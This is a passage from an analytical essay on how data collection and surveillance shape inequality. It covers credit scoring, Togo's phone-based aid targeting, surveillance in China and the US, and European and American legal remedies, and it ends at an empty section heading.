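More data doesn't always reduce inequality, because its effect depends on what the employer would have assumed without it. A study by Autor and Scarborough, discussed by Wozniak and by Doleac and Hansen, looked at a company that introduced a job test on which minority applicants scored lower. The company hired more productive people, but the racial mix of its staff stayed the same. Doleac and Hansen point out that such a test hurts a group only if employers had previously thought better of its members than the results justify.

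### Thin credit files

Lenders face the same problem as employers, and they have more data on some people than on others. A person who has had a mortgage, two credit cards and a car loan has a long credit file, but a lender may reject someone who has always rented and paid cash because their thin file contains too little evidence.

Suppose a lender approves applicants only if it estimates their chance of default at below 10 per cent. In each of two groups, half the applicants have a 4 per cent chance of default and half have a 20 per cent chance. The first group has long files, which classify applicants correctly as safe or risky 90 per cent of the time. Applicants who look safe default at a rate of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 per cent, so the lender approves them. The second group has shorter files, which are right only 60 per cent of the time. Applicants who look safe default at a rate of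 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 20 = 10.4 per cent, so the lender rejects the whole group, even though its members are as likely to repay as those of the first.

Thin files can also help borrowers. If the lender's limit were 15 per cent, it would approve everyone in the second group but only half of the first. Poor information harms people when lenders are strict, as they usually are for large loans such as mortgages.

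Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the anonymised credit records of 50 million people to measure how accurately credit scores predict default among different groups of American mortgage applicants. To judge accuracy for applicants who never got a mortgage, they checked whether those people later defaulted on another loan, such as a car loan. By a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from people who repay, a widely used credit score performed 7 to 9 per cent worse for minority and low-income applicants than for others. Using a separate model of lenders' decisions, they estimated that the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

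A better algorithm would hardly help. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but the difference in accuracy barely changed. About half of that difference came from the contents of the credit files, such as how many loans and how many years of history they covered. The lack of data also creates a feedback loop, because people who can't borrow now will have thin files later.

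Blattner and Nelson estimate that the gap in mortgage approvals would shrink by about half if credit scores were as precise for minority and low-income applicants as for everyone else. Nearly half of the additional minority applicants approved would be people whom lenders had been wrong to reject by their own standards. The estimate comes from a simulation that leaves actual differences in default risk unchanged, so those differences would account for much of the remaining gap.

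Rent payments and bank transactions could help fill in thin files, because many people who have never had a loan have paid rent for years. The simulation assumes that scores become equally precise and doesn't test whether any particular kind of record would achieve this. Much would depend on what landlords report. If they report missed payments, some tenants with thin files will end up with bad ones. Reporting only on-time payments avoids this, but lenders may then suspect people who have no rent record.

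### Finding the poor in Togo

Governments can also fail to help people because they lack data about them. When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send cash to people who could no longer work, but it had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011. Its programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the occupations listed in the voter register. Later that year it expanded to the country's 100 poorest cantons (Togo's smallest administrative areas), with enough money for 29 per cent of the people there.

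In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped an aid programme choose its recipients. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the poorest cantons. They then surveyed thousands of mobile phone users about their living standards, matched the answers to the users' phone records, and trained a model to predict poverty from the records alone. The programme paid the subscribers the model ranked as poorest about $10 every two weeks.

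To test the method, the researchers asked how many of the poorest 29 per cent each approach would have missed. They did this for the rural programme and for an imaginary national one, for which they had better survey data:

| How the programme chooses people | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
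| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| A full register with a detailed means test | not tested | 37% |

In Togo in 2020, using phone records to identify poor people missed between 4 and 21 per cent fewer of them than selecting people by where they lived. It missed 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that need a full register, but Togo had no such register and no time to build one, so the fair comparison was with selection by place. The phone method still missed half of the people it was meant to find.

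The comparison left out people without phones. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men but only 33 per cent of women had a phone. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and that choosing recipients by where they lived treated demographic groups less evenly than the phone method did. These findings are good evidence about households with phone records, but they can't show how many women the programme missed because they had no phone. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) notes the same weakness in a similar study in Afghanistan.

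Phone records also identify poor households better in some places than in others. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compares four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual household wealth was 0.59 in Togo, but only 0.20 in a rural sample from one Afghan province, where most people were similarly poor. The records hardly predicted who was short of food, which matters greatly in an emergency. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares phone records in Bangladesh with means tests and with asking villagers who was poor. Means tests were the most accurate, but the researchers estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' aid programmes once the cost of surveys is included. Phone records have the advantage when a programme has little money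 per household it must screen.

### Measuring discrimination takes data

These researchers could measure gaps between groups only because they knew who belonged to which group. Blattner and Nelson had to merge credit files with a marketing company's data to learn people's race and income. Aiken and colleagues needed survey answers about sex and ethnicity. Britain's welfare department can't test its fraud model for racial bias because it lacks data on race. Removing such data from a system makes any unfairness harder to find and doesn't make the system fair.

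The need to detect unequal treatment is a strong argument for collecting some sensitive data, but not for recording everyone. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another. An auditor needs about 1,600 people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, even if the agency deals with millions. The auditor can also withhold the sensitive data from the staff and software that make the decisions.

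### What critics answer

In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part I*, the legal scholar Noah Zatz accepts, for the sake of argument, that ban the box widens the racial gap in callbacks. Zatz replies that critics should blame the employers who stereotype Black applicants, not the law. Zatz is right about who is at fault, but a legislature also has to predict what employers will do, and Agan and Starr's experiment is evidence about that.

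Zatz's stronger objection, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, is that the argument against these laws ignores how racial harms accumulate. In the example with two groups, employers who could see records still interviewed 60 people from Group A and 80 from Group B. If Group A has more records partly because police watch it more closely, then the extra data narrowed the gap in interviews but carried the disparity in policing into hiring. An employer that ignored both records and race would interview equal numbers. Many ban-the-box laws move in that direction by also forbidding employers to withdraw an offer because of a conviction that has little to do with the job (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025).

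Other critics object that people may gain access to a market on bad terms, which these critics call predatory inclusion. A lender that used to refuse poor applicants may use better data to offer them expensive loans. Blattner and Nelson's study can't test this, because it models who gets a mortgage and deliberately leaves out the price. Blattner and Nelson also cite research that found unequal loan terms between groups even at lenders that use modern software. A smaller gap in approvals could therefore accompany a larger gap in interest payments. The objection doesn't apply to Wozniak's result, since the Black men who moved into industries that tested for drugs earned more and had better benefits. It also doesn't apply to Togo, where people received cash they did not have to repay.

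Data that an agency collects to help people can later be used against them, as when officers searched Virginia's number-plate records for what appeared to be immigration enforcement. The phone records in Togo revealed a lot about people. According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), the record of a mobile money transfer includes both people's phone numbers, the amount, the time and the balance in each account. That information could be as useful to a tax collector or a creditor as it is to an aid programme. Aiken and colleagues' figures on who received money don't address this risk. Neither do the child protection trials in which risk scores were followed by fewer injuries or fewer reports of maltreatment, because those trials measured what happened to the children and not what else an agency might do with the files.

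Deleting the phone records after the payments are made would reduce the danger, and that may be enough for a single emergency. A permanent programme would have to keep collecting them, because the method depends on recent data. In Togo, it lost nearly all of its advantage over choosing recipients by where they live when the model or the records were about 18 months old.

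## Whether surveillance strengthens governments against their critics

The phone records used to identify poor households in Togo could also show who called whom before a demonstration. An authoritarian government that learns to trace such calls may have less reason to use the records to find poor households.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator most fears the few people willing to organise a protest. They hide their views to avoid punishment, so the police don't know who they are. Because mass arrests would damage the economy and might provoke an uprising, the dictator spends money on welfare and public services, which keep most people content enough not to join a protest.

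A town of 1,000 people, 10 of them organisers, shows how information changes this calculation. Providing services that keep everyone content costs the ruler 1 per person, or 1,000 in total. Detaining someone costs 20, including the resentment it causes. If one in ten police suspects is an organiser, the police must detain 100 people to catch all ten. That costs 2,000, so the ruler pays for services instead. If surveillance raises the share to one in two, the police need to detain only 20 people, which costs 400, and the ruler can cut the services. The ten innocent people in jail lose most, but the 980 residents the police never suspected also lose their services.

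Xu applies the theory to stable dictatorships that can't fund themselves from oil or similar income. An elected government that cut services in this way could lose the next election.

### What has become cheap

East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents, and relied on a large network of informers. It needed people to read the information it collected. Automated analysis removes much of that need, and its price is falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

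If judging a day of one person's messages cost as much as answering one of those questions, screening a city of a million people would have cost $300,000 a day at the earlier price and $400 a day at the later one. At five minutes per person, the same screening would take more than 10,000 clerks.

Acting on the results of surveillance still takes a lot of work. If a model checks a million people a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, the police have 1,000 innocent people to look into every day. Someone also has to install the cameras, obtain the messages and make the arrests. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how China's government has combined digital surveillance with grassroots organisations.

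### Police databases, spending and political prisoners

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system proposed in 1998. It connects population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. A local official told Xu in 2015 that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

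Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that didn't. After the first phase ended in 2005, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in counties with a completed system, depending on the method. Their welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, and their agricultural spending by about 10 million yuan less. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, where the yearly number of known political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county, compared with an average of 0.13.

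The proportional increase is large because the starting number is very small. It amounts to about one extra prisoner per county in ten years, and the count includes only cases that human rights groups heard of. But the comparison is fairly convincing, because the pilot counties were spread across all the provinces, earlier political arrests did not predict which counties took part, and the result holds even when Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest, are excluded.

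The evidence for the spending result is weaker. Xu identified the early finishers from about 40 police bureaus that the ministry had commended, and a well-run bureau may also be good at winning money. The data cover only two years after completion. The cameras' effects on public services were also uneven. Pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than the comparison predicts, but no clear change in the number of school pupils or welfare centres.

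By 2017 the gap in political prisoners had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide.

### Face recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether face recognition reduces unrest. The researchers combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchasing records. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

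Places with more unrest buy more face recognition technology, so a simple comparison might suggest that the technology causes protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people turn out. They tested whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where police already had more face recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half where police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no difference.

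Beraja and colleagues considered whether prefectures that buy a lot of AI might just be better governed. They looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. The main estimate is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in its simplest form, but passes once the researchers adjust for population. A fall in reported unrest doesn't show that people have fewer grievances, and the researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

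Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This fits the idea that software replaces some watchers while creating work for people who interpret its results.

Surveillance can also discourage people whom the police never arrest. In later experiments by Xu, which Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022) summarises, both human and digital surveillance deterred political participation. Digital surveillance is less intrusive, so Xu expects it to spread with little resistance. However, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that its effect on everyday obedience in China weakens as people get used to it and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule.

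### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has used surveillance most intensively against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a phone app that officers use to add data to the database. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, stopped using a smartphone or avoided their own front door. It also marked dozens of ordinary internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

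In one week of June 2017, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to internment camps and arrested another 706, together about two thirds of the list. The Chinese government says that it was fighting terrorism and that the camps were vocational training centres. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

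Repression in Xinjiang was much broader than the kind in Xu's theory, which predicts that better information lets a ruler punish a few people. Officials there used a long list of weak signs to detain a large part of a minority, so the database made mass detention easier to organise. The decision to detain people on that scale was political, and carrying it out took a great deal of labour. Chinese state media reported in 2018 that more than a million officials had been paired with local families, whom they visited and stayed with.

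### Tax, health and benefit records in the United States

Democracies hold similar records, usually in separate agencies with separate rules. In March 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to share more data with one another to find waste and fraud. The government has also used shared records to find people to deport.

In July 2025, the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply each person's actual address with its request. Raymond (2026), in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, reports that ICE could instead obtain an address by entering any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that wasn't a real postcode. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records before a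 judge blocked the policy in November 2025.

An appeals court unanimously upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The government had argued that the block hindered law enforcement. Pillard called that argument "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

The rule that the IRS broke was written to protect a president's critics. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax records after Watergate exposed abuses of them under President Nixon. The government relies on an exception for criminal investigations. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that judges in another appeals court suggested in autumn 2026 that the government's reading of that exception could open nearly anyone's tax returns to officials.

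The use of health records has been harder to restrict. The administration said in 2025 that it was sharing Medicaid data to keep ineligible immigrants from receiving benefits. A judge in California limited what ICE could use, but court filings in July 2026 revealed that Medicaid officials had improperly given ICE data about millions of people. ICE had then passed the data to Palantir, a data analysis company (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). The judge later told the government and the 22 states in the case to agree on exactly whom the limits protect (Law360, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

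The government has also won in court. A judge in New York refused to block the federal health department's plan to share information about aid recipients with the Department of Homeland Security. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the charities challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. People may be unable to prove such harm until officers come to their homes, when it is too late to take back the data.

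### Surveillance of speech

The government uses these programmes to find immigrants it wants to deport, whatever their politics, but another American case did involve critics. In 2025 the government set out to cancel visas and deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian activism, saying that they supported terrorism or harmed foreign policy. In July an immigration official testified that analysts had received about 5,000 names, mostly from a website that profiles critics of Israel, and had written reports on 100 to 200 people. In September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the deportation policy violated the right to free speech.

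The analysts wrote reports on at most 4 per cent of the names. Language models could draft reports on the rest in an afternoon, so it matters whether AI companies can refuse this kind of work.

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allow any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that a supplier should not dictate how the military uses a lawful tool.

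On 27 February Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and, after criticism, added wording against domestic surveillance. A judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

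The disagreement matters because American law allows so much surveillance. If the law barred officials from analysing purchased records in bulk, a contract for "any lawful use" would not permit that analysis either. A company's refusal offers limited protection, since an agency can go to a competitor or run an open model itself.

Britain uses AI for more routine immigration work. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 describe a Home Office tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. Officials must explain their decision in writing only when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office says that the tool makes work more efficient and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. In April 2025 it published the results of a trial of software that it hoped would speed up asylum decisions by summarising interviews. The software saved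 23 minutes a case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Neither tool identifies critics, but people who can be removed from a country have good reason to be careful about criticising its government.

### Does surveillance follow power?

Surveillance may be a result of entrenched power more than a cause of it. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for almost half a century before the Golden Shield Project began, and Beraja and colleagues found that police bought face recognition after unrest. Political institutions also affect whether governments restrict surveillance once people learn of it. Xu notes that Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 led Congress to restrict surveillance of phone calls, while dictatorships continued to expand their systems. In authoritarian countries, people may not learn of it at all. Guo and Kostka write in *Knowing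 Is Disturbing* that such governments largely conceal digital control and use propaganda to make it seem normal.

The two studies of China still found changes after particular places acquired the technology, while the ruling party stayed the same. Surveillance therefore seems to add to the power a government already has. Researchers don't know how much it adds across a whole country, because they can't compare today's China with a China that never built these systems.

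Citizens can also record officials. Feldstein recalls in *How dictators digital dilemma constrains leaders choices* that a decade before his book on digital repression, many people saw digital tools as "liberation technology". Phones have sometimes justified that hope. On 24 January 2026, Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a gun, but bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone, and an agent appearing to take a gun from Pretti's waist before the shots.

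A video can disprove an official account without changing how officers usually behave. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned cameras among 2,224 police officers in Washington, D.C. They found no significant effect on the use of force or complaints. The police also keep the footage from body cameras, whereas a bystander can publish a video immediately.

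Governments can make it harder for people to share what they see. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the US attorney general demanded it. The Justice Department said the app endangered officers.

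## What the proposed remedies change

Most proposed remedies act on only one of the links between data collection and inequality. A right to an explanation, for example, gives people some of the knowledge a company has about them, but doesn't change how often a camera records them. Many of the laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Some governments are also withdrawing existing protections.

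### Consent, access and explanation

Individual rights mainly address one-sided knowledge. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people refuse some kinds of collection and get a copy of their data. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent.

The economists Aridor, Che and Salz found that refusing data collection had little effect on prediction at a company that tracks visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR took effect, the company could observe about 12.5 per cent fewer people, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer, and its predictions of who would buy something did not get noticeably worse. This is only one company, but the result fits Viljoen's argument that other people's data can reveal what one person withholds.

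Two rulings by the European Court of Justice have strengthened the right to an explanation. In the first, a lender refused a German woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court disagreed in December 2023, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

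The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to know which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

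Suppose such a customer learns that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can now correct a mistake about her address, but she can't tell whether the rule rejects immigrants twice as often as other people. She would need the results of many applicants to find out. People can sometimes get this kind of evidence by pooling their individual records, as the British Uber drivers did with their trip data.

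### Europe's plan to loosen its data rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could refuse a person's request for their data if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A driver who wants records for a pay dispute might then get nothing. A European Trade Union Institute study found that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights, according to Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts, which would make the SCHUFA ruling less useful to borrowers.

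The EU member states agreed on their version of the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data but make it easier to train AI on such data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb complained of "massive loopholes for AI" (noyb, *AI*), while a Swedish business federation complained that the member states were backing away from simplification (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

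The case for loosening the rules is mainly about cost. Supporters say the package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Compliance costs can also give the largest companies an advantage over smaller ones. A €50,000 audit takes 5 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns €1 million a year, but only 0.005 per cent if it earns €1 billion.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found some evidence that privacy rules can favour large companies. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. They mostly dropped smaller ones, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google's and Facebook's market shares grew. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising. Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by putting the heaviest duties only on large companies, as the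 EU did when it required platforms with at least 45 million users to give researchers access to data.

### Correcting a model when the records are unequal

Fairness adjustments act on predictions. They can fail when the records used to measure fairness come from unequal collection. Take two districts with 1,000 residents each, where 100 people in each break a certain law. Police watch District A closely and record 60 of its offenders, but only 20 in District B. A model treats the districts identically, flagging 80 of the 100 offenders and 90 of the 900 innocent people in each. An auditor who has only the police records counts every unrecorded offender as innocent:

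| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Unrecorded offenders flagged | 32 | 64 |
| People with no recorded offence | 940 | 980 |
| False positive rate the auditor measures | 122 of 940 (13.0%) | 154 of 980 (15.7%) |

The model appears biased against District B. If the auditor corrects this by unflagging innocent people in B until the measured rates match, about 63 innocent people remain flagged in B, compared with 90 in A. The correction makes a fair model unfair to District A, which police already watch more closely.

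To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs information from outside the police records. Random checks would provide it, and so would a log of where officers patrolled, which the correction by Ensign and colleagues uses. Obermeyer and colleagues could remove most of the bias in the hospital software because they had data on patients' health as well as their costs. No adjustment can help people who are missing from the data. Even a careful correction may not last, as Amsterdam found when it tried Smart Check on new applicants.

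### What the EU's AI Act bans

Some laws forbid particular uses of data, however good the model is. Two bans in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on social scoring applies to companies and public bodies that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It prohibits scoring that leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the data's source, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts, such as a spouse's nationality. A lender may still score people on relevant financial records, and an agency may still look for fraud using income and earlier claims. Decisions based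 on those records can reflect past inequality without breaking the ban.

The Act also forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Under the guidelines, forecasts about places also generally fall outside the ban. A European police force could therefore use a system like PredPol, which could still produce the feedback loop that Lum and Isaac simulated.

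The EU's AI Act treats most systems that decide on credit, jobs and benefits as high-risk rather than banning them, and sets rules for their data, documentation and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Bans on surveillance pricing

American states have begun to restrict prices based on personal data. Since November 2025, New York has required shops that set prices this way to tell the customer. In June 2026 its legislature passed a ban on the practice but left digital price tags legal (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). New York would be the third state with such a law, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. But the governor had not signed the bill by 19 November, when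 business groups were asking for a veto and the state's attorney general was defending it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*).

New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries in July. It applies to data that companies collect online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in shops (MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026)). The state also barred shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026)). In November the New York City Council approved a broader ban that includes services (Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*).

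These bans on personalized prices should help customers who would be charged more because they have no other shop nearby. They could hurt poor customers who would have been offered lower prices, unless the law allows such discounts. Laws about personal data may not cover random price tests, which may be what Instacart ran. A ban on personalized prices for shoppers doesn't stop employers from setting personalized pay.

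### Disparate impact

American discrimination law has a remedy, disparate impact liability, that applies to decisions whatever data went into them. It covers rules that harm one group much more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Harvard EELP, an environmental and energy law programme, explains that the details vary between fields, but the person complaining generally needs statistics to show that the rule caused significant harm to a protected group. If the rule has a legitimate purpose, that person must also show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve it.

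Suppose a lender's model approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants. Another model would approve the same share of white applicants but 58 per cent of Black applicants, and the same share of borrowers would repay. Disparate impact law gives the lender a reason to look for the second model and use it. If the law covers only intentional discrimination, the lender can keep the first model unless someone proves that it chose that model because of race. Such proof is rare when a model has learned from old records.

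The federal government has been abandoning the disparate impact standard since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the standard from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The education department followed in July 2026 (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)), as did the health department, which did not ask for public comment first (LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). The housing department proposed to drop its own rules in January 2026, according to NAA's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

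The law firm Dorsey (2025) called the immediate effect of the Justice Department's rule "more academic than practical". The department had already decided not to bring these cases, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not bring them under that part of the law (National Law Review). But the rule removes a standard that a later administration could have enforced.

The change in lending may matter more, because borrowers can sue lenders themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now holds that the federal credit discrimination law doesn't cover disparate impact. Its rule took effect on 21 July 2026, after the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The rule also limits lending programmes designed to help disadvantaged groups. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts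 community developers sued in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the organisations representing them.

The disparate-impact standard still applies under other laws. Congress wrote it into employment law, so an agency can't repeal it there, and the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Many states have their own versions (Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

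The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is a serious objection to setting a different cut-off for each race, but a weaker one to replacing a model with another that applies the same criteria to everyone. Even then, the lender has to measure results by race to compare the two models.

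### Local control of police cameras

Limits on data collection directly affect how exposed people are to surveillance. More than twenty American cities and counties require elected officials to approve police surveillance technology before officers use it, and some have banned face recognition.

Police don't always comply with limits on face recognition. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run face recognition searches that their own cities prohibited. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance limited such searches to specific suspects in violent crimes, but the newspaper found in 2025 that police there had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years.

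It is harder to evade a decision that removes the equipment. At least 20 Virginia localities pulled away from Flock's licence plate cameras between July and early September 2026, according to Malinak (2026), in *At least 20 Virginia localities have pulled away from Flock Safety devices*. More followed in October:

| Place | Cameras | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Henrico County | 122 | Police announced on 6 October that they would end the contract within seven days |
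| Damascus | 3 | The town cancelled its contract and police were to cover the cameras with bags |
| Richmond | 99 | The mayor said on 10 October that the city would not renew a contract that runs to June 2027 |
| Alexandria | not stated | The police chief cancelled the contract on 27 October, with the cameras to go off that Friday |

Police chiefs and a mayor announced several of these decisions under public pressure, so not all of them were votes. Inequality was not the main reason officials gave. Moreno (2026), in *Henrico to drop Flock cameras over privacy concerns*, reports that the county doubted whether Flock's national network protected its data. The county had renewed the contract less than three months earlier. Moreno also cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 50 officers nationwide who had been accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers.

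Activists in Richmond can cite the findings on race from Hampton Roads (Ludwig, 2026, *In Virginia, Racism and Redlining Are Fueling a Flock Camera Backlash*). They also worry that the city will just switch to another supplier. The mayor has suggested a network limited to Virginia (Harris, 2026, *Richmond is Dropping Flock, But the Technology Could Remain*). That might keep federal agents out, but it would leave the same neighbourhoods under the cameras. In Alexandria, the council planned to discuss rules for any future surveillance technology, and the vice mayor denied that the city was merely changing suppliers (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*).

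Richmond has already cut the time it keeps records from 21 days to 7. If its cameras recorded someone about 5.7 times a day, as the complaint says Norfolk's did with one driver, the police would hold about 40 sightings of that person instead of 120. For someone recorded a quarter as often, the number would fall from 30 to 10. Both would have more privacy, and the difference between them would shrink from 90 sightings to 30, but the first person would still appear in the records four times as often as the second.

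Richmond's police chief, Rick Edwards, told reporters that his department would "notice the loss" of the cameras. He credited them with helping to solve serial stabbings and a child abduction, and said they spare frightened witnesses from testifying. If he is right, ending their use will do the most harm in districts with a lot of violence, where many residents are poor. But a list of solved cases doesn't show how many the police would have solved anyway. Because Virginia's localities gave up their cameras at different times, researchers could compare how many crimes police solve in places with and without them.

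### Giving groups control of data

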